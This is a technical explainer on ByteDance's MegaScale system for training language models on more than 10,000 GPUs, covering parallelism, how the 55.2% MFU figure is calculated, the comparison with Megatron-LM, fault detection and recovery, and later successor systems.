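# MegaScale: ByteDance's system for training language models on more than 10,000 GPUs

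## What MegaScale is and what the 12,288-GPU figure measures

MegaScale is the system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses to train large language models on more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI training. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, to improve its predictions, and it takes far too much arithmetic for one machine. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated that a single Nvidia V100 GPU would need about 288 years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). MegaScale divides the work among thousands of GPUs and includes tools that engineers use to keep training going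 when some GPUs break.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. Thirty of the paper's 32 authors worked at ByteDance, and the other two, Yinmin Zhong and Xin Jin, at Peking University. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 23 February 2024 and published it that April at NSDI, a conference on networked computer systems. The system extends Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training framework, and runs in ByteDance's own data centers, where it trains models for the company's products.

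### A speed test and a production run

The paper's best-known result is 55.2% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. MFU is the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput used for the model's computations. Jiang and colleagues measured it in a benchmark by timing training steps on a model roughly the size of GPT-3. One step took 6.34 seconds.

The paper's results table also gives a "training time" of 1.75 days for this configuration, which is an extrapolation rather than the length of an actual training run. At the measured speed of 1.984 million tokens per second, 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days. The 300 billion figure is conventional, since GPT-3 trained on that many tokens and Narayanan and colleagues had already used it to convert measured speeds into days. The table has sixteen such rows, for two systems and various numbers of GPUs,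 and completing all of those runs would have taken 379 days. Jiang and colleagues' conference slides are less clear on this point than the paper, because the slide is titled "Strong-scaling training performance for the 175B model over 300B tokens", which sounds like a completed run.

The paper also describes a production run, separate from the benchmark, in which ByteDance trained an unnamed proprietary model with "hundreds of billions" of parameters on several trillion tokens. The run used more than 10,000 GPUs, lasted several weeks, and restarted over 100 times. That duration is plausible because, at the benchmark's speed of 1.984 million tokens per second, a trillion tokens takes just under six days, so a few trillion would take a few weeks. The paper reports the 55.2% figure only for the benchmark and the restarts only for the production run.

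### How 12,288 GPUs share one model

The benchmark divides the work in three ways. Eight GPUs share each layer of the model, eight such groups share the stack of layers, and 192 copies of this 64-GPU arrangement run in parallel, for a total of 8 × 8 × 192 = 12,288 GPUs.

Splitting each batch among the 192 copies of the model is called data parallelism. Each training step uses a batch of 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each copy gets 32 sequences. Each copy uses its sequences to compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The copies then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so their parameters stay identical.

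Data parallelism is the simplest of the methods, but it would fail here on its own for two reasons. First, 175 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, while the largest version of Nvidia's A100 GPU has 80, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters. Second, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, data parallelism alone can use no more GPUs than there are sequences in the batch, so a batch of 6,144 would leave half of this cluster idle.

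Tensor parallelism splits the work inside a layer. Most of a layer's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, and each of the eight GPUs in a tensor-parallel group multiplies by its own slice of the matrix. In Megatron-LM's scheme, the GPUs must combine partial results for every small batch, twice per layer on the forward pass (which computes the model's predictions) and twice more on the backward pass (which computes the gradients). This much communication is tolerable over the fast links within a server but hardly anywhere else, so the group has eight members because ByteDance's servers hold eight GPUs.

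Pipeline parallelism then divides the layers among servers. The model has 96 layers, so each of the eight servers in a copy holds twelve. A copy's 32 sequences pass through the servers in small portions called microbatches. While the second server works on the first microbatch, the first server starts on the next. Servers exchange data only where one group of layers ends and the next begins, which suits the slower network between servers.

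The drawback is the pipeline bubble. At the start of a step the last server has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and on the backward pass the servers fall idle one after another as the work drains away. For p stages and m microbatches, Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time as a fraction of the useful computing time:

bubble = (p − 1) / m

With eight stages and 32 microbatches of one sequence each (a natural assumption), this comes to 7/32, or about 22%. Both MegaScale and Megatron-LM reduce it by interleaving. Each server holds six separate pairs of layers instead of twelve consecutive layers, so the first server holds layers 1 and 2, then 17 and 18, and so on. A microbatch passes through every server six times, the pipeline fills six times faster, and the bubble shrinks to about 3.6%. But the servers have to send each other six times as much data.

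### Working out the 55.2%

FLOP stands for one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. MFU divides the arithmetic that the model needs per second, at the speed observed, by what the GPUs could do at their peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second)

The paper gives every number needed to check the 12,288-GPU figure except the GPUs' peak throughput. Each step processes 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 12.58 million tokens, in 6.34 seconds, which is 1.98 million tokens per second. Jiang and colleagues' slides show the standard rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass needs about twice as much. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs 1.05 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the cluster performs about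 2.08 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

The MegaScale paper identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's Ampere generation. Narayanan and colleagues give the 16-bit peak of the A100, an Ampere chip, as 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The peak for 12,288 A100s is therefore 3.83 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and dividing the training run's rate by that peak gives 54.4%.

This is slightly too low, because the rule of six leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares the tokens of a sequence with one another. That work grows with the length of the sequence, regardless of the number of parameters. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the usual correction as 12 × layers × hidden size × sequence length. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and it matches the number of GPUs, 12,288, only by coincidence.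 The correction adds 29 billion FLOP per token and raises the result to 55.8%.

The published 55.2% lies between the two, probably because MegaScale's sliding-window attention compares each token with only a fixed number of neighbors, so only part of the correction applies. The Megatron-LM result fits this explanation. Megatron-LM ran without the sliding window, and the formula with full attention gives 41.3%, close to the published 41.2%.

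For MegaScale on 12,288 GPUs, Jiang and colleagues list a utilization of 55.2% but an aggregate speed of 2,166.3 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), which would be 56.5% of the peak. The speed looks like a typing error, because 55.2% corresponds to 2,116.3, which differs by one digit. Even with full attention, the printed throughput accounts for only about 2,141 petaFLOP per second, and the speed and utilization columns agree in MegaScale's three other rows with the same batch size. The figure to use is therefore 55.2%.

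Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the arithmetic the model requires, so it isn't directly comparable with figures that include repeated work. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again later. MFU counts this arithmetic once, even though the GPUs do it twice. Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia included the repeated work in their 2021 results, and reported 44% of peak for a model of 39 billion parameters. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* converts the same measurement into an MFU of 34.6%. The 52% of peak that the Nvidia team reported for a trillion-parameter model also includes repeated work, so the gap between its MFU and MegaScale's 55.2% is larger than 3.2 percentage points.

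### Why every GPU waits for the slowest

The slowest part of the cluster determines the step time of 6.34 seconds. Training is synchronous, so no copy of the model can start the next step until all 192 have contributed their gradients to the current one.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces how a delay spreads. If one GPU is slow, the seven others in its server have to wait, because they need its partial results for every layer. The server is one stage of a pipeline, so the stages after it run short of work. That copy of the model then finishes its 32 sequences late, and the other 191 copies, on 1,528 healthy servers, sit idle until its gradients arrive.

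Engineers could let the copies run without waiting for each other, or drop a late copy's contribution. Lin and colleagues note that few teams do either, because both change the course of training and may make the model less accurate. A common remedy in older kinds of distributed computing is to have spare workers duplicate the slow ones' tasks, but this assumes that machines need to synchronize only occasionally.

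To measure the time lost to waiting, researchers took records of 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long every job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. They found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than their simulated version, and that the delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Much of the delay came from an uneven division of the work rather than from bad machines, for instance when the last pipeline stage had more to compute than the others. A small group of slow workers accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average.

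A GPU that stops altogether is worse than a slow one. Jiang and colleagues describe how a single fault can leave the whole cluster stuck in a communication operation, waiting for data that will never come, until the software reports timeouts on many machines. Each minute of this wastes about 205 GPU-hours on 12,288 GPUs.

### What MFU leaves out

The benchmark MFU is calculated from the duration of completed steps, so it falls when a slow machine lengthens them but need not fall when a dead machine stops the run. ByteDance therefore also measures effective training time, the share of a run's total time that goes into steps that count toward training progress. Jiang and colleagues put it at over 90% for the production run. A later ByteDance paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), again reports the two measures separately, with effective training time of up to 97% in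 two production jobs. Multiplying the two gives the share of the GPUs' peak achieved over a whole run, so 55.2% MFU during steps and 90% effective training time would give about 50%.

MFU also doesn't measure speed directly, because it is relative to the chip's peak, which varies between chips. The H100, from the Hopper generation that followed Ampere, has a 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so at an MFU of 17.4% it would do as much useful arithmetic per second as an A100 at 55.2%.

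The figure also isn't evidence that the model learns anything. A change to the architecture can let the GPUs process more tokens per second but make the model worse at predicting them, and a timing test wouldn't detect the worse predictions. MegaScale's speed depends partly on architectural changes, including sliding-window attention. Jiang and colleagues ran separate experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model to check how these changes affect learning.

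## Controlled tests: how much faster MegaScale ran, and why

Jiang and colleagues compared MegaScale with Megatron-LM in two tests. They kept the batch size fixed as they added GPUs in one, and increased it with the number of GPUs in the other. On the largest clusters, MegaScale's MFU was 1.34 times Megatron-LM's with a fixed batch size, but only 1.13 times with a growing one.

### Fixed and growing batches

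The fixed-batch test used the 175-billion-parameter model and 6,144 sequences per step.

| GPUs | MegaScale MFU | Megatron-LM MFU | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 59.1% | 48.7% | 10.4 |
| 6,144 | 57.3% | 47.8% | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 54.9% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| 12,288 | 55.2% | 41.2% | 14.0 |

On 12,288 GPUs, a training step took 6.34 seconds with MegaScale and 8.57 seconds with Megatron-LM, a ratio of 1.35. The ratio of their model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is slightly lower because sliding-window attention reduces the arithmetic counted for MegaScale a little.

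Both systems lose efficiency as the cluster grows, because each copy of the model gets fewer sequences, 128 on 3,072 GPUs but 32 on 12,288. Each copy then does a quarter of the computing but still exchanges the same volume of gradients. The pipeline bubble also grows, from 0.9% of useful computing time to 3.6%, which would explain about 1.6 of the 3.9 percentage points that MegaScale lost. Megatron-LM lost 7.5 points with the same pipeline schedule, so most of its loss has another cause, probably communication that it didn't overlap with computing.

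For the growing-batch test, Jiang and colleagues used a 530-billion-parameter model and set the number of sequences equal to the number of GPUs. One copy of this model takes up 280 GPUs, so each copy always had 280 sequences to work on. MegaScale held steady at 54.3%, 54.1% and 54.3% on 2,240, 4,480 and 11,200 GPUs. Megatron-LM slipped from 49.2% to 48.8% and 48.2%. (The paper's text puts this decline at 1.6%, but the plotted values differ by 1.0 point.)

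Megatron-LM also scales well when each copy of the model has plenty of data to process, but MegaScale's advantage grows when the batch is small for the size of the cluster. Jiang and colleagues consider tests with a fixed batch size more realistic, because teams can't enlarge the batch indefinitely without harming the model's learning.

### Changes to the model and its optimizer

Some of MegaScale's speed comes from changing what the cluster computes. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two main parts: attention, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Normally the MLP works on the output of attention. Jiang and colleagues write the standard layer as

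y = x + MLP(LN(x + Attention(LN(x))))

and replace it with a "parallel transformer block":

y = x + MLP(LN(x)) + Attention(LN(x))

Here x is the layer's input, y is its output, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales the numbers to a standard range. Standard layers also add attention's output directly to y, a term missing from the first formula. In the parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same input and the layer adds up their outputs. The MLP therefore doesn't have to wait for attention, and the GPUs that share a layer can exchange data once per pass instead of twice. The drawback is that the MLP can no longer use what attention computed in the same layer. Jiang and colleagues cite Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM as evidence that this doesn't hurt models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

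Sliding-window attention cuts the number of comparisons between tokens from about s × s to s × w, where s is the length of the sequence and w is the size of the window. Distant tokens can still affect one another indirectly, because each layer carries information one window further. The smaller number of comparisons saves little in this benchmark, because with sequences of 2,048 tokens they make up less than 3% of the arithmetic even under full attention.

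MegaScale also changes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. It replaces the usual choice, Adam, with LAMB, which adjusts the size of the update separately for each layer. Jiang and colleagues found that LAMB could handle batches four times as large without a loss of accuracy. Larger batches speed up training because the pipeline has to fill and drain only once per step, however many microbatches pass through it.

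They put the reduction in idle pipeline time at 87.5%, but the correct figure is 75%. With p stages, m microbatches and v interleaved chunks per server, they write the idle time of four ordinary steps as

(4/v) × (p − 1)/m

and that of one step with a fourfold batch as

(1/v) × (p − 1)/(4m)

Replacing four ordinary steps with one large step reduces idle time by 75%. Filling and draining the pipeline takes (p − 1)/v times as long as one microbatch, whatever the batch size, and four ordinary steps incur that delay four times while the large step incurs it once. The second expression is a sixteenth of the first, which would make the reduction 93.75%, but each expression measures idle time relative to the useful computing in a single step, and the large step contains four times as much computing.

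To check that these changes don't harm learning, Jiang and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models. A model with parallel blocks and sliding windows reached a training loss (a measure of prediction error) comparable to Megatron-LM's over more than 100 billion tokens. LAMB with a batch four times as large matched Adam's loss after about 250 billion tokens. ByteDance then used all of these changes in production, for a model more than ten times as large and trained on trillions of tokens. That model's loss kept falling, but no standard model was trained alongside it, so nobody can tell whether the changes harmed it. The tests compared only training loss, not performance on tasks.

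### Running the same computation faster

MegaScale's other techniques don't change the model's mathematics. The most valuable ones let GPUs compute while data is in transit.

The GPUs within a server normally pause a layer's arithmetic while they exchange inputs and results. MegaScale splits the multiplication into chunks and computes one chunk while the GPUs transfer data for the next. It does this in the MLP, where the multiplications are largest and can overlap with the most communication.

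Training software often combines sending and receiving between pipeline stages into one operation, so the slower of the two delays both. While the pipeline is filling, a server only needs to receive its next input before it can compute, so MegaScale separates the two operations and sends results while computing. It applies the same idea in reverse while the pipeline drains. Between these two phases, it runs transfers in both directions during computation.

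To save memory, each copy of the model stores only a share of the gradients and the optimizer's data, so the copies have to collect the latest parameters before the forward pass and combine gradients after the backward pass. MegaScale does this one chunk of layers at a time, so a transfer for one chunk can overlap with computation on another. The first collection and the last combination have no computation to overlap with. MegaScale moves the first collection to the start of the step, while the GPUs are still waiting for training data.

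MegaScale also reduces smaller overheads. A GPU program consists of many short routines called kernels, each of which takes time to start and to move data to and from memory. MegaScale merges several of these kernels and uses FlashAttention-2, a faster implementation of attention. It prepares the next step's data while the GPUs are still combining gradients. The eight GPUs in a server need identical input, so one data loader reads it from disk for all of them. Previously, eight loaders competed for the same disk bandwidth.

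ByteDance also tuned the network between servers. Three layers of switches connect more than 10,000 GPUs, and each switch has as much bandwidth to the layer above as to the layer below, so traffic between distant servers doesn't pass through a narrower link.

Traffic can still pile up because switches choose among equally good routes by hashing, a calculation on the packet's header that works much like a random draw. Two large flows can land on the same link while others stay empty. ByteDance split each 400-gigabit port facing the servers into two 200-gigabit ports, so that an upward link can carry two flows from these ports at full speed. It also connected each server's eight network cards to eight different switches, and placed servers that exchange a lot of data under the same switches, which can serve up to 64 servers.

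The remaining problem is congestion. An overloaded switch can signal its neighbors to stop sending, which also delays unrelated traffic in the same queue. The default congestion control, DCQCN, caused too many of these pauses at this scale. ByteDance wrote its own version, which combines the warning marks that switches put on packets with precise measurements of round-trip times.

### What each technique contributed

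To separate these effects, Jiang and colleagues added the techniques one after another to Megatron-LM, training the 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs.

| Technique added | MFU | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Megatron-LM) | 47.7% | |
| Parallel transformer block | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Sliding-window attention | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| Overlap in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 2.5 |
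| Overlap in data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.5 |
| Efficient operators (kernels) | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Miscellaneous, including data loading | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| LAMB, with three times the batch | 65.3% | 3.0 |

The parallel block, the sliding window and LAMB together account for 8.6 of the 17.6 points, so almost half of the improvement comes from changing the model or its optimization. The other 9.0 points come from running the same computation faster.

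The total of 17.6 points also overstates the gap between the two systems, because the batch grows from 256 to 768 sequences in the last row. Megatron-LM gains from a larger batch too, and reached 53.0% on 256 GPUs with a batch of 768 in the scaling test, which cuts MegaScale's lead to 12.3 points. LAMB can't explain that lead, or the 1.34 ratio on 12,288 GPUs, because its speed advantage comes from the larger batch and both systems used the same batch size in those tests. Without the LAMB row, changes to the model make up 5.6 of the remaining 14.6 points, or 38%.

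Jiang and colleagues attribute the 3.0-point gain in the last row to a smaller pipeline bubble. By their formula, though, the bubble would shrink only from 1.8% to 0.6% of useful computing time, which would add about 0.8 points. The rest probably comes from spreading the fixed overhead of each step, such as combining gradients, over three times as many sequences.

Each row's gain also depends on which optimizations were added before it. For instance, hiding communication within a server presumably helps less once the parallel block has removed some of that communication.

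### How fair the comparison is

There are reasons to think the comparison is fair. Both systems used the same batch size at each scale, and the baseline is a public version of Megatron-LM that Jiang and colleagues chose for its stability and features when they began their experiments. The conference also assigned Deepak Narayanan, lead author of the 2021 paper on Megatron-LM, to oversee the MegaScale paper's final revisions as its "shepherd". He was well placed to object to an unfair baseline.

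However, the baseline was a version of Megatron-LM from 11 January 2023, 13 months before ByteDance's preprint. It can't have included FlashAttention-2, which came out in July 2023. The 1.34 ratio compares MegaScale with what was available when ByteDance started, and a competitor in April 2024 could have downloaded something newer.

The ablation also doesn't show how much ByteDance's network tuning contributed, because it was on for both systems. The ablation ran on 256 GPUs, which hold only four copies of the model, compared with 192 on 12,288 GPUs, and there is no breakdown for the larger cluster. Hiding the communication between copies may well add more than 1.5 points at the larger scale.

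Random variation may also affect these results. Jiang and colleagues found that identical runs reached different MFU depending on whether they included slow machines, yet the tables give a single number for each configuration. I would not expect this variation to produce a 14-point lead, but it could easily explain the slight rise in MegaScale's MFU between 8,192 and 12,288 GPUs, and it makes the smallest steps of the ablation uncertain.

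Outsiders couldn't have settled these questions from the paper alone. Jiang and colleagues wrote that they were working on releasing components through veScale, a GitHub repository, but didn't list the components or promise to release the whole system.

### Megatron-LM on newer GPUs

Nvidia has since built similar techniques into its own software. The software's GitHub page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, lists overlapped communication for data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and reports up to 47% MFU on H100s. In a test with a fixed batch size and a model the size of GPT-3, MFU fell from 47% on 96 GPUs to 42% on 4,608. In the 4,608-GPU run, each GPU processed 1,024 tokens per step, the same as in MegaScale's test on 12,288 GPUs.

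Megatron-LM's 42% and MegaScale's 55.2% are shares of different peaks, so the 13-point gap doesn't show that Megatron-LM is still behind. On an H100, 42% is about 415 trillion FLOP per second, while 55.2% on an A100 is 172 trillion. Memory and network speeds have grown less than arithmetic speed, so a faster GPU spends a larger share of each step waiting, and its MFU tends to be lower even though training is quicker. A fair test would run both systems on the same GPUs, but the MegaScale paper has no results for Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

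MFU also depends on which number format's peak speed it is measured against. Hopper GPUs can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same training speed gives about half the MFU when measured against the 8-bit peak. Nvidia's *Performance Summary* avoids this by listing FLOP per second per GPU separately for each format, but those figures still depend on software and settings. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 GPUs, Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 1,233 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, while a separate Nvidia benchmark gives 1,648 trillion.

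### ByteDance's later systems

The type of model matters as much as the chip. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, describes a successor for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic but adds communication, because the experts sit on different GPUs. In one of ByteDance's models, communication took up 32% of training time.

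MegaScale-MoE divides each sequence among the GPUs in a server for attention and gives each GPU whole experts, instead of splitting individual matrices among them as MegaScale did. It also sends gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. It trained a 352-billion-parameter model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 240 to 1,440 H800 GPUs. Jin and colleagues used the best parallel layout they could find for each system.

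Its MFU was only 32.5% on 240 GPUs and 27.9% on 1,440, around half of MegaScale's. Yet on 1,440 GPUs it processed about 980 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 161 in MegaScale's largest test, because each token uses only a fraction of the model and the chips are faster. MFU was low partly because routing tokens takes time but involves little of the arithmetic that MFU counts. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of execution time in a conventional model, Llama-3 405B, but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, which uses experts. The H800 also lowers MFU, because it has 3.2 times the A100's arithmetic speed but only 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, and slower links to the other GPUs in the server.

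*ByteScale* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training on documents of very different lengths, and used MegaScale as the baseline. The tests ran on a cluster of more than 12,000 GPUs of an undisclosed type, with documents of up to about two million tokens. In ByteDance's own dataset, nearly 80% of samples had 4,000 tokens or fewer, but MegaScale's fixed layout spread every sequence over as many GPUs as the longest one needed. This caused a lot of unnecessary communication between GPUs. ByteScale assigns short sequences to single GPUs and balances the remaining work. It was up to 7.89 times as fast as MegaScale on a public dataset of code and up to 4.26 times as fast on ByteDance's. The gains were largest with the longest maximum lengths, where the fixed layout was least efficient.

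*MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models that also process images and sound. These models have a separate encoder for each type of input, and the encoders' share of the work changes with the mix of data. The system spreads the encoders over all the GPUs and schedules them alongside the language model. On up to 512 GPUs it was 1.27 to 7.57 times as fast as four other systems, although the researchers had to build their own version of one closed-source competitor. Its MFU ranged from 17.0% to 38.2% depending on sequence length, and they report a 17% gap in MFU between real and synthetic data. MegaScale's 2024 benchmark used sequences that were all 2,048 tokens long, about the easiest kind of data to divide evenly among GPUs.

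## The production record: how faults were found and repaired

The speed tests timed only steps that finished. Over several weeks of training, GPUs, cables and programs fail, and one failure can stop the whole job. Jiang and colleagues explain how MegaScale finds and repairs most of these faults automatically, and report how well this worked in their production run.

### From a fault to a restart

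A central program called the driver starts and supervises the job. A background program on every server regularly sends the driver a message, called a heartbeat, that contains the server's address, the state of its training processes, their log output and network traffic figures.

The driver may detect a GPU failure from a missing heartbeat or from an error message in the logs, which it searches for keywords as they arrive. Network traffic can reveal faults that produce no error message. Each training step sends similar amounts of data in a similar pattern, so a change in the pattern suggests a fault. The driver starts the repair itself if traffic stops, and alerts an engineer if traffic only drops or fluctuates.

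To make a repair, the driver suspends training everywhere and has each server test itself. The first tests measure bandwidth inside the server, from its network cards to its memory and GPUs and from one card to another. Then the eight GPUs exchange data with each other, and servers that pass run a joint test with neighboring servers under the same switch. ByteDance chose a short set of tests that covers the common faults, because long tests would keep the whole cluster idle and inaccurate ones would remove healthy machines.

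The driver blocks the servers that fail. Kubernetes, the software that allocates machines, replaces them with an equal number of servers that have passed the tests. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

### Checkpoints and start-up time

MegaScale saves checkpoints in two stages so that the GPUs don't spend a lot of time waiting for the data to reach storage. Each GPU first copies its data to the server's main memory, which takes several seconds, and then goes back to training. A background process then moves the copy to a distributed file system. Because each save interrupts training only briefly, engineers can save often and lose less work in a crash.

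Training has to wait while a checkpoint loads, because the GPUs need the parameters. The file system's bandwidth is the bottleneck when thousands of GPUs read from it at once. GPUs in the same position in different copies of the model need much of the same data, so MegaScale has one GPU in each such group read the shared data and broadcast it to the rest. In the benchmark's layout, which has 192 copies, this would reduce the reads of that data from 192 to one per group.

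The GPUs also have to set up their communication groups before training can start. On 2,048 GPUs, this took Megatron-LM 1,047 seconds, so 100 restarts would have added up to 29 hours of set-up. The processes coordinated through a data store that handled one request at a time. Replacing it with Redis, which doesn't make them queue, cut the time to 361 seconds. Each process also waited for the entire cluster after setting up each of its groups. ByteDance reordered the set-up to avoid most of these waits, which cut the time to under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

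### What happened in the production run

Jiang and colleagues report that the system automatically detected, located and repaired over 90% of the run's faults. Detecting a fault and running diagnostic tests took less than 10 minutes on average, and training caught up to its pre-crash progress within another 15 minutes.

These figures fit the run's effective training time of over 90%, despite more than 100 restarts. If 100 restarts took 25 minutes each, they would add up to about 42 hours, or 6% of a four-week run. All other losses could then total about 25 hours before effective training time fell below 90%, or two and a half hours for each of ten faults that needed an engineer. In a shorter run, the same 42 hours would be a larger share, at 8% of three weeks or 12% of two.

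The average of under 10 minutes depends on automation. In *Minder*, Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined seven months of ByteDance's records from 2023 and found that manual diagnosis took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days. Their tool, Minder, compares measurements such as processor use across a job's machines. The machines do nearly identical work, so one that differs from the others for long enough is probably faulty. Minder takes 3.6 seconds on average, and about one in ten of the machines it flags is healthy.

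### Faults that the self-tests missed

Some of the remaining faults were hard to diagnose. Identical jobs ran at different speeds, for example, but a standard matrix multiplication test on single GPUs found no difference between machines. Jiang and colleagues then built a timer that measures important sections of code on every GPU, with so little overhead that it can stay on in production. A heat map of the results showed that about 0.5% of machines were markedly slow. The scheduler assigned machines at random, so only some runs included the slow ones.

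Certain hosts took about 10% longer for the same forward computation in every experiment, which suggested the problem was in the hardware rather than the software. Removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 points. One might expect a larger gain, because the forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic, and slowing it by 10% could lower MFU by almost two points.

Amazon's engineers had similar trouble with machines that passed health tests but ran slowly. In *Guard*, Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) explain that when a network card fails, Nvidia's communication library can reroute its traffic through another GPU's card without raising an alarm. The job continues, but in one case each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Amazon began to monitor servers during training and to test them under realistic workloads before using them in production. The variation in step time between runs fell from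 20% to 1%.

A few machines can cause much of the trouble. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that, over 73 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was excluded from a job.

ByteDance's engineers also saw MFU decline gradually during training. Steps were getting longer while computation time stayed stable, so the delay had to be in communication. The last communication in each step combines the gradients, and network bandwidth hadn't changed, so some GPUs must have been starting this operation late. A test with only two copies of the model confirmed this, as first one GPU lagged and then the other, by a growing margin. The engineers traced the delays to certain PyTorch operations and to garbage collection, in which Python pauses a program to free unused memory. After they changed or removed the code responsible,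 MFU stayed roughly constant.

Garbage collection remained a problem in other ByteDance jobs. Lin and colleagues found that a pause can last hundreds of milliseconds and that processes pause at different times, each holding up all the others. Making every process collect garbage together every 500 steps sped up one job by 12.6%. But the right interval depends on the job, and a job can run out of memory and crash if the interval is too long. ByteDance therefore leaves the feature off by default, and few teams have adopted it.

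When a defective GPU got stuck while communicating, the machines waiting for it timed out, and their many error messages made the cause hard to find. Jiang and colleagues had every GPU process log its current operation when it timed out. The waiting processes did so but the stuck ones couldn't, so the faulty machines were the ones with missing logs. A diagram of which GPUs were waiting for which made the missing logs easy to spot.

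Logs don't always help engineers find a fault. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job in which one defective GPU froze all the others almost simultaneously, with no error message on any machine. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. The Mycroft tool tracks the progress of data transfers inside each communication operation. In production, it detected anomalies within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60%.

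Network connections also dropped out for a few seconds at a time. The communication software's default timeout was so short that it reported a failure before the connection came back. A longer timeout let jobs survive the interruption. Poor link quality between network cards, cables and switches caused the dropouts, and stricter checks of cable quality and signal strength reduced them to an acceptable level.

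### ByteRobust and the eviction of whole groups

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes ByteRobust, a later system that ByteDance presented at the SOSP conference in October 2025. The paper criticizes MegaScale for detecting abnormal network traffic but leaving people to find the machine responsible. The criticism is fair, because MegaScale's driver does no more than alert an engineer unless traffic stops completely. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

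ByteRobust often removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of looking for the exact cause. When a job hangs, it records which functions each process is executing. Most healthy processes are at the same point in the code, so the system looks for the ones that differ and finds the group they share, such as the servers of one pipeline. It evicts that group, restarts training with spare machines, and leaves the diagnosis for later. In one case, ByteRobust evicted six machines, and several days of testing showed that two had defective GPUs.

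In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a pipeline group takes up eight machines. When a group is evicted, usually only one or two of its machines are faulty, but losing the six or seven healthy ones wastes little compute compared with keeping all 1,200 machines waiting. Evicting a whole group could remove every copy of part of a checkpoint, so each GPU stores a backup on a machine outside its groups.

Over three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs and slowdowns. The paper's table adds up to slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096. The failures came from 778,135 training jobs, most of which must have been small, so they are weak evidence of how often a large run fails.

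The hardest faults are cases of silent data corruption, in which a GPU produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of them. ByteRobust can search for the rest by rerunning a smaller version of the job on groups of machines, then regrouping the machines and running it again. With 24 machines, the first round might show that the faulty one is among machines 12 to 15, and the second that it is 1, 7, 13 or 19, so it must be machine 13. The method is slow, but only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs required it.

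Diagnostic tools also raise false alarms that lead ByteRobust to remove healthy machines. Nvidia's tool once caused a slowdown by removing a setting that had kept the GPUs' clock speed fixed.

### Is 97% better than 90%?

ByteRobust's effective training time reached 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, compared with over 90% for MegaScale. Meta's figures rose similarly, from over 90% for a model with 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024) to 95–97% for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

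| Run | GPUs | Length | Interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Effective training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MegaScale | over 10,000 | several weeks | over 100 | about 0.4 | over 90% |
| ByteRobust, conventional model | 9,600 | three months | 175 | 0.2 | up to 97% |
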